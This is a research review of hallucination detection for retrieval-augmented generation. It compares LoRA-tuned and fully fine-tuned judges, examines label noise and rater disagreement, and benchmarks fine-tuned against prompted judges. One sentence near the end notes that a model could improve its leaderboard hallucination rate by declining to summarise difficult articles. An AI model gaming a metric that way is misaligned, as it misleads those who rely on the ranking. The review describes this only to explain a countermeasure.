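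In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) used QLoRA to train a 13-billion-parameter judge on one A100 graphics processor with 40 GB of memory. Niu and colleagues had used four A100s to train all the weights of a model that size. In *LoRA-Based Fine-Tuning of Local LLMs for Hallucination Detection in Indonesian RAG Systems*, Arthana, Gunantara and colleagues (2026) report a saving of about 70% in model memory. That is slightly less than the 75% expected from storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16, presumably because the scaling factors and some layers stay at higher precision.

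### One base model with several adapters

Since the base model never changes, several adapters can share one copy of it. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) presents five adapters for Granite 3.2 8B, an open IBM model. One rewrites a user's question so it makes sense without the rest of the conversation. The other four predict whether the retrieved documents contain an answer, estimate how certain the model is, add citations, and judge each sentence of an answer for hallucination.

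A system built this way could keep only one 8-billion-parameter model in memory, using it without the adapter to write an answer and then switching on the judging adapter to check that answer. The writing model and the judge would share nearly all their weights, and probably many of the same weaknesses. This overlap matters most for factuality errors, which a judge often has to detect using what it learned in training.

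### Judges trained with LoRA

Arthana and colleagues tuned three models to sort Indonesian answers about human–computer interaction into four types: faithful, factually wrong, not grounded in the context, and illogical. The other two teams tested their judges on RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues' human-labelled English corpus. The table gives macro-F1 over the four types for the Indonesian judges and F1 on the "hallucinated" label for the English ones, so the two groups of scores are not comparable.

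| Base model | Language | Rank | Training data | Test responses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Indonesian | 16 | about 726 answers | about 182, five times | 84.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | Indonesian | 16 | about 726 answers | about 182, five times | 51.9 |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | Indonesian | 16 | about 726 answers | about 182, five times | 44.4 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | English | 8 | machine-written conversations | 900, question answering only | 72.2 |
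| Llama-2-7B | English | 32 | RAGTruth training set | 2,700 | 74.8 (mean of four runs) |
| Llama-2-13B | English | 32 | RAGTruth training set | 2,700 | 78.8 (mean of four runs) |

**The Indonesian judges.** The dataset has only 908 answers, so Arthana and colleagues split it into five parts and tested each model five times, each time training on four parts and testing on the one left out. Each test used about 182 answers, so an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of roughly five points either way. Gemma's accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 87.4% across the five tests. Pooling the five tests narrows the margin to about two points, far less than Gemma's lead over the other models.

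The reason for that lead is less clear. Each model had about 68 weight updates, at one-fiftieth of the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) that Mulakkayala and colleagues used. Llama-2 and Phi-3 may not have trained for long enough. The results cover only the tuned models, so they do not show how much of its score Gemma could have reached with a prompt alone.

When Arthana and colleagues merged the three kinds of hallucination into one label, Gemma's accuracy rose to 98.1%. It missed 9 of 681 hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 8 of 227 faithful ones. This result is excellent, but the test was easy. An AI model wrote all the answers to order, one of each type for each passage, so the errors may share a recognisable style. As described, the five parts of the data are balanced by label but not by passage, so a test answer could come from a passage the judge had already seen in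 training. The four-way results are probably more informative. Gemma recognised 96.5% of faithful answers but only 71.4% of illogical ones, which it often mistook for factual errors.

Danilevsky and colleagues trained their Granite adapter, which has the lowest rank in the table, on data from outside RAGTruth. They generated conversations about three public document collections and labelled the answers with an entailment-based method. The adapter still had a higher F1 (72.2) than the Llama-2-13B judge that Niu and colleagues fully fine-tuned on RAGTruth's training set (68.2). Prompted GPT-4-turbo caught more hallucinations on the same questions (91% against 77%), but only a third of its flags were right, compared with two-thirds of the adapter's.

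This shows that a rank-8 adapter can be enough for a competitive judge. The comparison can't establish that LoRA is better than full fine-tuning, because Granite 3.2 is a different base model, about two years newer than Llama-2, and the training data differ too. The four-point gap on 900 responses could also be partly chance.

Mulakkayala and colleagues trained each of their RAGTruth judges five times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the adapter's starting values. One run in five failed at each size. The failed 7B judge returned empty text on all 20 examples they inspected, although its training loss looked normal. They did not find the cause. The failed 13B run scored 41.4, while the other four scored between 77.5 and 79.6.

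A team that trained only once could therefore have reported a score near 80 or near 40 for the same method. The repeated runs also weaken the case for the larger model. Among the usable runs, the 13B judge led by 3.9 points on average, but the 95% confidence interval was −5.5 to 13.4. Since training an adapter takes fairly little compute, it makes sense to train several and test each one before using any.

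*Roberta with Low-Rank Adaptation and Hierarchical Attention for Hallucination Detection in LLMs* (Lu and Li, 2025) reports 91.5% accuracy with LoRA and 85.8% without it for RoBERTa, a small encoder. But Lu and Li also changed how the model's attention works, so the gain may have nothing to do with LoRA. They give neither the rank nor the size of the dataset, and they introduce the results table as coming from a "demand forecasting component", which makes the results harder to trust.

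*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* used LoRA to tune two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs of sound and hallucinated examples. The untuned models had scored only 53–58% on factual text in the benchmark's own test set. Tuning made both models better at detecting, locating and correcting errors on that test set, but worse on some outside tests.

### Does LoRA cost accuracy?

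Controlled comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning on hallucination judges are hard to find. The closest substitute is a comparison between two studies that both trained Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth and tested it on the same 2,700 responses. Mulakkayala and colleagues' QLoRA judge averaged an F1 of 78.8 over its four usable runs, and Niu and colleagues' fully fine-tuned judge scored 78.7. The QLoRA judge trained for three passes through the data and the other for one, with different learning rates, so either method might still be better under matched settings. The scores show no sign of a large loss from QLoRA, even with the frozen weights rounded to 4 bits.

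In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) ran a much better controlled experiment on a related task, labelling user prompts as safe or unsafe. They used an encoder and a decoder (a model that generates text) with 400 million parameters each, pretrained on the same data. They trained all the models on the same 29,095 examples and ran most versions 15 times. The rank-16 adapters had 8.1 million trained parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the full model. The table shows balanced accuracy on 1,709 test prompts.

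| Model and training target | Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Full minus LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, classification head | conventional | 82.6% | 84.6% | +2.06 |
| Decoder, classification head | conventional | 78.0% | 80.8% | +2.75 |
| Decoder, written verdict | conventional | 78.7% | 81.3% | +2.65 |
| Decoder, written verdict and reason | conventional | 82.7% | 82.6% | −0.08 |
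| Encoder, classification head | tuned | 84.4% | 84.1% | −0.37 |

In the first three rows, LoRA scores two to three points lower than full fine-tuning, but the last row suggests that the learning rate caused the gap. Alderete and colleagues started with the conventional learning rates from earlier research, which were ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. They then tried six rates for each method on separate validation data. Each method did best at a quarter of its conventional rate, which improved LoRA by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning by only 0.2. At five times the conventional rate, LoRA fell to 68.0% and full fine-tuning only to 83.2%.

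With tuned rates, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the methods was −0.75 to 0.00 points, well inside the two-point margin the team had set in advance for calling them equivalent. The standard deviation between LoRA runs also fell from 2.0 points to 0.7. The team tuned the rates only for the encoder, so it is unknown whether tuning would close the gap for the decoder.

Adding a reason to the training target closed the decoder's gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning without changing the learning rate. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote a one-sentence reason for each training label, and the decoder learned to write the verdict followed by the reason. This raised LoRA's accuracy by 4.0 points. Full fine-tuning gained about 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. A sentence of the same length with no real content did not help LoRA. Because the verdict comes first,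 the reason cannot influence it when the model is in use, so the whole benefit must come from training. Developers of low-rank hallucination judges could try this, though FaithLens, from Si and colleagues, puts its reasoning before the label.

These results may not fully apply to judging hallucination. A safety classifier reads one short prompt, while a faithfulness judge compares a claim with a source text that may be long. Most of the judges above are also about 20 times larger than these models.

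Earlier comparisons, which Alderete and colleagues review, mostly found that LoRA performed slightly worse than full fine-tuning. It averaged about two points lower across more than 100 language tasks, and a stricter study with 10 to 20 runs per method found a gap of 0.7 to 1.9 points on the larger datasets. The gap also depends on which matrices get adapters. In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, LoRA matched full fine-tuning when every linear layer had an adapter, but not when only two of the attention matrices did.

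The gap was wider for code and mathematics. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues found that adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B on both. Rank 256 closed the gap when the model trained on instructions and answers, but not when it trained on large amounts of raw text.

Judging should be easier for a small adapter than code or mathematics, where the model has to learn from every token of a long solution. A label of "supported" or "hallucinated" carries at most one bit of information, so the 15,090 responses in RAGTruth's training set supply at most 15,090 bits if each has only that label. A rank-16 adapter has 131,072 adjustable numbers for a single 4096 by 4096 matrix, and Arthana and colleagues attached adapters to seven matrices in every layer. Judges that write out their reasoning must learn more than a label, so they may need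 a higher rank.

A developer who tunes the learning rate and adapts every linear layer will probably lose a point or two at most, and perhaps nothing. That loss is smaller than the difference between base models in the Indonesian study, and far smaller than the loss from using a failed run by mistake.

### Fine-tuning the model that answers

Some research on hallucination detection also uses LoRA, but without a fine-tuned judge. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to tune the models that answer questions, then measured how well seven existing detectors could tell those models' wrong answers from their right ones. The detectors rely on signs of uncertainty in the answering model's own output, such as a low probability for its answer or disagreement among ten answers to the same question.

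Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) raised the models' accuracy by only 0.1 to 6.1 points, but it raised the AUROC of some detectors by up to about 14 points. Detectors that compare several answers or use the probability of the whole answer improved most consistently, while those based on the uncertainty of individual tokens had mixed results. Full fine-tuning produced the same broad pattern in all nine combinations of model and dataset tested, so the effect does not depend on LoRA.

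Hu and colleagues link the gains to the length of a model's answers, which varied less after tuning. This may make real disagreement between answers easier to spot. To check whether short answers alone were enough, they gave an untuned model examples of short answers in its prompt. On the two datasets where the model had to answer from memory, the examples did not make the lengths more uniform, and the detectors did not improve.

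A company that fine-tunes its answering model should therefore retest any uncertainty-based detector it uses with that model. But the study doesn't show how well LoRA trains a judge, because the fine-tuned models were not used as judges. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) doesn't show this either. LoRA achieved better validation performance than full fine-tuning in every experiment in that paper, but the models were learning to answer factual questions, not to check answers against a source text.

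## How far do human raters agree with one another?

A judge model is scored against labels from human raters, who miss errors, flag correct sentences and disagree about what a source text implies. Some of their labels are therefore wrong, and others could reasonably go either way, so a judge can lose points for a correct verdict.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that 7% of the labels in a test set are wrong, at random. A perfect judge would disagree with every wrong label and score 93%. A judge that is right 90% of the time would match the label when both are right (0.90 × 0.93 = 83.7%) and when both are wrong (0.10 × 0.07 = 0.7%), so it would score about 84%. In general, with two possible labels, a judge with true accuracy a, tested on labels with error rate e, scores

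a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The gap between the two judges shrinks from 10 points to 8.6, but the better judge still comes out ahead.

When raters' errors aren't random, a weaker judge can score higher than a perfect one. If raters mislabel 7% of the examples, a perfect judge scores 93%. A weaker judge that made the same mistakes as the raters on all of that 7%, and was wrong on another 3%, would score 97%. If it made as many mistakes but shared none of them with the raters, it would score 83%. Fine-tuned judges are the most likely to benefit from shared mistakes, because they often learn from labels that the same raters produced.

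Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, checked the labels in four datasets of source texts and claims. They had four language models label 160 examples from each dataset. Where the models' combined verdict differed from the dataset's label, two of the researchers relabelled the example without seeing the verdict or the original label. They concluded that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset.

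DeBERTa-v3, a small encoder fine-tuned on other examples from the same datasets, ranked second of nine models on the original labels and eighth on the corrected ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.80, while prompted GPT-4's rose from 0.81 to 0.93. The correction method somewhat favours large models, since a label could change only if their predictions had disagreed with it. Another fine-tuned model fell only from first to second, so training on flawed labels doesn't always lower a model's rank this much.

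### How often raters agree

Many studies don't report how well their raters agreed. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Agreement was high in 20, medium in 15 and low in two, and the other 27 gave no figure. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that some researchers left out poor results. Only six of the evaluations included examples in the raters' guidelines.

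Agreement varies widely among the studies that measure it. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), two raters checked short answers to factual questions. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, students and AI researchers marked factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. The table compares these results with those of Nahum and colleagues, who also hired crowd workers. The statistics are versions of kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement.

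| Study | Raters | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valjakka and colleagues | two, with a written protocol | 300 short answers | 0.81 |
| Nahum and colleagues | two researchers, before discussion | 222 disputed examples | 0.49 |
| Nahum and colleagues | the same two, after discussion | 222 disputed examples | 0.85 |
| Nahum and colleagues | crowd workers, three per example | 400 examples | 0.07 |
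| Cecil and Freedman | mixed backgrounds, two or more per section | 1,741 sections of medical answers | 0.15 |

The short answers were easier to check. Raters compared each answer with a reference answer and looked things up only if that was not enough. They flagged contradictions and specific false claims. The protocol also settled a common dispute in advance by having raters accept true details missing from the reference, which a strict faithfulness rule would count as hallucinations.

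Although their agreement score was only 0.15, pairs of medical raters gave a section the same label 85% of the time, nearly always because neither had marked an error. When one rater did mark an error, another marked one in the same section less than a quarter of the time, which is the more worrying figure for a test of hallucination judges.

Nahum and colleagues' two experts raised their agreement from 0.49 to 0.85 by discussing their differences, but another pair might settle them differently. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* used extra votes instead. Two raters labelled each sentence in the first round, and up to four more joined if there was no clear majority. The researchers then removed several raters whose labels a statistical model had identified as unreliable. If three raters were each right 85% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would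 be right 94% of the time. Voting helps much less when raters tend to miss the same errors.

### Wrong labels and ambiguous claims

Low agreement can mean that a rater made a mistake or that the claim has no clear answer. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tried to separate the two. They took 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, about half labelled supported and half unsupported, and had four large language models check them. When at least one model contradicted the human label, another model reviewed the reasoning for the contradiction. This left 344 examples in which the reasoning looked sound. Two of the researchers inspected each one to judge whether the reasoning was correct and whether any point in it was debatable.

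In the first round, the raters agreed on 52.4% of the examples. These were the most contested fifth of the collection, so people agree more often than this in general. If the raters had agreed on all the other examples, the overall rate would have been about 91%, close to the 91.8% that Niu and colleagues reported for responses in RAGTruth.

After checking their own work in a second round, Seo and colleagues classed 117 examples as mislabelled, 159 as ambiguous and 68 as errors by the models. They corrected the mislabelled examples and combined them with the other clear examples in a test set called ClearFacts. They put the ambiguous examples in a separate set, GrayFacts, and sorted them into four kinds, which covered all but 2.5%.

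| Kind of ambiguity | Share of GrayFacts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the source text is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | The source text gives a surname, and the claim gives a full name. |
| Linguistic: the wording has several reasonable readings | 29.6% | A betting company says a tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant". The claim says that it apologised. |
| Knowledge: the reader needs a fact from elsewhere | 20.1% | The reader has to know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. |
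| Numerical: the verdict depends on rounding | 10.1% | The source text says 1,000.3, and the claim says 1,000. |

In the "Red Devils" example, a model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as names for the same football club and accepted the claim. A rater who doesn't follow football could reasonably reject it. Seo and colleagues classed this as a knowledge problem, but it is also contextual, because the reader has to work out which club "United" means. Clearer instructions, such as whether raters may use common knowledge, could settle some of these cases, but they would not settle whether "no offense was meant" is an apology.

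Cleaning the labels changed the ranking of the nine models that Seo and colleagues compared. The table shows macro-F1 for the top five, with ranks in brackets. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck was the only fine-tuned judge, and the other eight models worked from a prompt.

| Model | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 (2nd) |
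| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 (6th) |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained to reason | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 (7th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained to reason | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 (4th) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 (1st) |

MiniCheck's score rose by 7.8 points, but it fell from second to fifth because the other four gained between 10.0 and 12.7. It finished half a point behind fourth place and 1.7 points behind third, and with about 1,590 examples, gaps that small could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain why it finished 4.2 points behind o1, which it had narrowly beaten before.

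The cleaning may still have favoured the large prompted models, because the researchers corrected or removed an example only if a large model's judgement differed from its label. They left the four models used for this screening out of the ranking, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may judge examples in similar ways.

This selection also helps to explain the very low scores on GrayFacts, where even MiniCheck did worse than chance. Every example in GrayFacts was included because a large model had contradicted its label, so similar models were bound to score badly. Seo and colleagues suggest another reason, that the benchmarks follow different conventions for ambiguous cases. Agreement between models is better evidence than these scores that the examples are ambiguous, because it doesn't depend on the labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 agreed on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only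 69.2% of GrayFacts.

The mislabelled and ambiguous examples together make up about 16% of the collection. Seo and colleagues warn that this figure does not apply to the full benchmarks, because they first used a model to remove statements that nobody could verify on their own, such as those with an unexplained "it", and then balanced the two labels. They also did not inspect most of the examples by hand, so they would have missed errors that the models shared with the original raters.

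### Giving the grey areas their own labels

Removing ambiguous examples makes a test cleaner but less like everyday use. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, kept them and gave them separate labels. Their benchmark has 750 summaries, written by ten models from 75 passages. The team chose passages whose summaries had divided existing judges, so the benchmark is deliberately hard. Eleven raters, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect words and gave them one of three labels:

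- **Unwanted:** the passage contradicts the words, or they are neither supported by the passage nor true.
- **Benign:** the passage does not support the words, but common sense, logic or world knowledge does, and a reader would accept them.
- **Questionable:** people could reasonably disagree about whether the words are a hallucination.

A summary with no marked words is "consistent". Two or three raters labelled each summary independently, then discussed their differences. They were encouraged to keep their own view if they were confident in it. Before the discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was sometimes as low as 0, even among specialists. After it, alpha was 0.749 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations, and 0.679 with "benign" as a third category. When the team instead counted benign summaries as consistent and made "questionable" the third category, alpha was 0.582.

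A pilot run had also revealed a version of the "Red Devils" problem. Many passages assumed knowledge of European sport that the raters lacked, so the team removed those passages.

Counting benign hallucinations can change which models look reliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third among the ten models, with a rate of 48%, when only unwanted hallucinations counted. When questionable and benign ones counted too, its rate was 83% and it came seventh. The second ranking suits a company that wants summaries to contain nothing beyond the source text, while the first suits one that doesn't mind helpful, true additions.

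How raters' labels are combined and counted also affects judges' scores. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label that any rater chose, then counted "questionable" as hallucinated and "benign" as sound. The best judge in their tests reached a balanced accuracy of only 62%. Tamber and colleagues used the most severe label that a majority of raters supported and left out benign and questionable summaries, which removed 151 of the 750. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, although both come from FaithBench.

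### Errors that raters miss

When a judge flags a summary that the raters passed, it may have caught an error they missed. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, investigated such conflicts in two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled every summary, gave a reason and quoted any hallucinated words. Two of the researchers then adjudicated all 41 QAGS-C summaries for which the models' labels and the dataset's label did not all match, and the first 100 of 242 such summaries in SummEval.

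The adjudicators agreed with each other on 87.8% of the QAGS-C conflicts and 83% of the SummEval ones. They chose "hallucinated" in 83% of conflicts on QAGS-C and 73% on SummEval. When both models opposed the dataset's label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C and 55 of 63 on SummEval. Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% when it was scored against the revised labels.

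These results may exaggerate the number of missed errors. The adjudicators saw the dataset's label and the models' reasons before they decided. A model that flags a summary can point to particular words, which may be more persuasive than a general statement that the summary has no errors. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons and quotations could have influenced the decisions. When discussion did not settle a case, a majority of five labels decided it, two of which came from the models under test.

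In Nahum and colleagues' study, experts working blind sided with the models in about 28% to 62% of disagreements, depending on the dataset. The studies used different datasets and models, so the explanations can't account for the whole gap between their results. Still, the figures from blind review are a safer guide to how often a disputed label is wrong.

Cecil and Freedman's medical study gives stronger evidence that raters miss real errors. GPT-5 searched the answers for errors that the first raters had overlooked, and medical experts reviewed the disputed sections. The experts gave an initial verdict before reading any comments from the raters or GPT-5, and 35% of those verdicts reported a major error. An individual first rater had caught only 21% of the errors in the experts' final labels.

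GPT-5's measured precision depended heavily on the reference labels. It was 2% on sections where all the first raters agreed, because they had unanimously marked an error in only six sections, and 90% after the experts' review. The 90% figure overstates GPT-5's precision, since the sections the experts saw were chosen partly on the basis of its own flags, and new runs of the same model scored lower. The experts' labels are not definitive either. Where two experts reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.05 because they marked most sections as wrong.

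The human raters who labelled RAGTruth, which many fine-tuned judges are trained on, probably missed errors too. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a refined set of labels that differs from the original in 1,546 cases. In 676 of them, the original raters had marked no hallucination. Over a third of the newly marked passages generalise beyond the source text, and a quarter contain a numerical or logical inconsistency.

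Seo and colleagues' corrections mostly went in the opposite direction. Between the original collection and ClearFacts, the number of examples labelled unsupported fell from about 870 to 693, while the number labelled supported rose slightly, even though the researchers had removed the ambiguous examples. So most of the mislabelled claims were supported ones that raters had rejected. Since raters can be too lenient on one test set and too strict on another, no single correction will work for both. A developer has to relabel a sample of the test set, ideally with raters who see neither the old labels nor a model's reasons.

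## How closely do fine-tuned judges agree with human raters?

In most tests, the best fine-tuned judges agree with human raters slightly less than the best prompted models do, but much more than prompted models of a similar size and age. In the most recent comparison, *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), a small prompted model beat six fine-tuned judges at picking out sentences that contain a hallucination.

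The table gives the main results. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the rows differ in measure, test material and treatment of unclear cases.

| Source and date | Test material | Measure | Best fine-tuned judge | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamber and colleagues, 2025 | four sets of summaries | balanced accuracy, averaged over the sets | MiniCheck 7B, 73.5% | GPT-4o, 77.4% |
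| Si and colleagues, 2025 | 12 tasks | macro-F1, averaged over the tasks | FaithLens 8B, 86.4 | GPT-5.2, 86.1 |
| *HAD*, 2025 | inserted errors | accuracy | HAD-14B, 89.1% | GPT-4o, 63.1% |
| *HAD*, 2025 | FaithBench summaries | balanced accuracy | HAD-14B, yes-or-no version, 57.7% | GPT-4o, 56.3% |
| Huang and Lane, October 2026 | six tasks | F1 on hallucinated sentences, averaged over the tasks | LettuceDetect and a RAGTruth-trained Llama-2-13B, 63.8 | GPT-5 mini, 69.1 |

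### Four sets of human-labelled summaries

Tamber and colleagues ran fine-tuned and prompted judges on the same four sets of summaries, from AggreFact, TofuEval, RAGTruth and FaithBench. The AggreFact summaries come from small summarising models that predate ChatGPT, and the TofuEval summaries come from larger models that summarised meetings. Bao and colleagues designed FaithBench to be hard.

The next table shows balanced accuracy when each judge read a whole summary at once. The prompted models all received the same instructions, including one to reason before giving a verdict.

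| Judge | Type | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110M) | fine-tuned | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| MiniCheck (355M) | fine-tuned | 74.2% | 66.3% | 54.4% | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| MiniCheck (7B) | fine-tuned | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | prompted | 72.8% | 67.6% | 69.0% | 53.4% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | prompted | 78.4% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 58.3% | 75.3% |
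| o3-mini | prompted | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | prompted | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |

The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck was the best fine-tuned judge, 3.9 points behind GPT-4o. It beat a prompted Qwen2.5 of the same size by 7.8 points and roughly matched prompted open models ten times larger. HHEM matched that Qwen model with about a sixtieth of its parameters. Fine-tuning can therefore make up for much of the disadvantage of being smaller, but size still helps. The small MiniCheck scored 11 points lower on average than the large one, although the two were also trained on different data.

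Changing GPT-4o's prompt can shift its score by about as much as its lead over MiniCheck. GPT-4o averaged 76.6% with a second prompt and 73.0% with a third, which had it check a list of separate claims. With the third prompt, it scored slightly below MiniCheck. The size of the lead also depends on the measure used. In macro-F1, GPT-4o averaged 71.9 and MiniCheck 70.8, a gap of only 1.1 points.

Every judge did much worse on FaithBench, where HHEM and both versions of MiniCheck were only a few points better than chance. HHEM and GPT-4o probably score lower on it than they would on ordinary summaries, because they were among the judges whose disagreements determined which articles went into FaithBench. MiniCheck had no part in the selection but still reached only 55.7%.

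HHEM's score on FaithBench rose from 52.6% to 66.7% when a 70-billion-parameter model first split each summary into claims. But the same step raised HHEM's average over the four sets by only 1.3 points and lowered the large MiniCheck's average by 2.3, so it does not help consistently.

### FaithJudge: human labels in the prompt

A general model can also learn from human labels without any change to its weights. Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, a prompt that shows a model how people labelled other summaries of the same article. The model receives:

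1. the article
2. several summaries of it by other models
3. the raters' annotations of those summaries, including the words they marked, the relevant parts of the article and the label they chose (unwanted, benign or questionable)
4. the new summary, which the model must label as consistent or hallucinated

FaithBench suits this method because it has ten annotated summaries of each article. To test FaithJudge, Tamber and colleagues had it judge each summary, giving it the other nine as examples. The table compares the result with each model's best balanced accuracy under the three ordinary prompts.

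| Model | Best ordinary prompt | FaithJudge | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 68.8% | 84.0% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 66.6% | 77.5% | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 64.3% | 73.2% | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 57.9% | 71.9% | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 60.9% | 60.8% | −0.1 |

Five of the six models improved by 9 to 15 points. With examples, even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen beat every judge that had none. A majority vote among several models reached 80–81%, which was worse than o3-mini alone.

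Using o3-mini, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones (87%). Those counts give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.64, which is not far below the human raters' agreement with one another on the same distinction after discussion (0.749 on Krippendorff's alpha, a closely related statistic). Most of FaithJudge's mistakes were missed hallucinations. Adding more examples to the prompt reduced these misses but slightly increased false alarms.

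The 84.0% excludes the unclear cases. FaithJudge flagged 34 of 84 benign summaries and 38 of 67 questionable ones, so its judgments of the questionable ones were close to chance. When Tamber and colleagues counted both kinds as hallucinated, FaithJudge's balanced accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 65.2% for o3-mini with an ordinary prompt.

The gains were smaller on RAGTruth, where ordinary prompts already worked fairly well. FaithJudge raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy from 81.6% to 85.4% on answers to questions, from 80.3% to 84.9% on summaries, and from 75.1% to 85.1% on overviews of structured records.

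Part of FaithJudge's advantage may come from repeated errors. If several models misread the same sentence of an article, the judge only has to recognise a mistake that a rater has already marked. This is useful for a leaderboard, where new models are tested on the same articles. It is little help to a company whose source texts change with every question, because people would first have to annotate several outputs for each new text. A fine-tuned judge needs no such annotations after training.

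FaithJudge's estimates of how often a model hallucinates also depend on which model does the judging. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71, o3-mini flagged 52, and Gemini itself flagged 31, so the estimated hallucination rate ranged from 6% to 14%. The judges agreed more on rankings. When the three models judged one another's responses and their own, all three ranked Llama 4 Maverick last and none ranked itself first.

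### The judge behind Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara's public leaderboard ranks models with a fine-tuned judge, HHEM. Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, compared the leaderboard's ranking of the ten models in FaithBench with one based on human labels. Relative to the human-based ranking, the leaderboard reversed 16 of the 45 pairs of models, while FaithJudge reversed six. A random ranking would reverse 22.5 on average, so the leaderboard did better than chance, but not by much.

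The comparison probably favours FaithJudge, because it judged the same summaries that the raters labelled. The leaderboard used a wider range of articles, and a model that does well on ordinary articles may do badly on the hard ones in FaithBench. Some of the 16 reversals could therefore reflect real differences between the articles rather than errors by HHEM.

Vectara has since replaced both the articles and the judge. According to its announcement of the new leaderboard, the new collection is private and has more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000. They cover fields such as law, medicine and finance, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are complex texts, such as a technical manual for an electronic device.

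The judge is now a commercial version of HHEM, according to that announcement and Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*. DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a third-party guide, identifies the version as HHEM-2.3 and dates the latest update to May 2026. The human-agreement scores above are for HHEM-2.1-Open, so they do not show how reliable the current rankings are.

The new judge would have to be much better than the old one to distinguish between the leading models. When the new leaderboard launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. If a judge wrongly flagged 3% of sound summaries, a model that never hallucinated would still score 3%. Differences of a percentage point or two near the top could therefore come from the judge's mistakes, especially if it wrongly flags one model's writing style more often than another's.

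The rate also excludes articles that a model declines to summarise. A model could rank higher by refusing difficult articles, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarises.

### FaithLens and GPT-5.2

Si and colleagues report the strongest result for a fine-tuned judge. FaithLens, with 8 billion parameters, averaged a macro-F1 of 86.4 over 12 tasks, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 80.7 for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. FaithLens also scored two points higher than DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, the teacher model that generated its training explanations. The test examples came from the collection whose labels Seo and colleagues had cleaned.

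FaithLens's lead of 0.3 points over GPT-5.2 is too small to show which is better. The cleaned collection has only about 1,590 examples, so chance alone could move either average by nearly two points. GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven of the 12 tasks, FaithLens scored higher on four, and they tied on one. FaithLens has the higher average because of two large wins, 79.0 to 72.7 on one set of news summaries and 87.2 to 79.8 on meeting summaries. Over the other ten tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged one point higher.

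FaithLens's lead over MiniCheck is more convincing. It scored higher on 10 of the 12 tasks, and the average gap of 5.7 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

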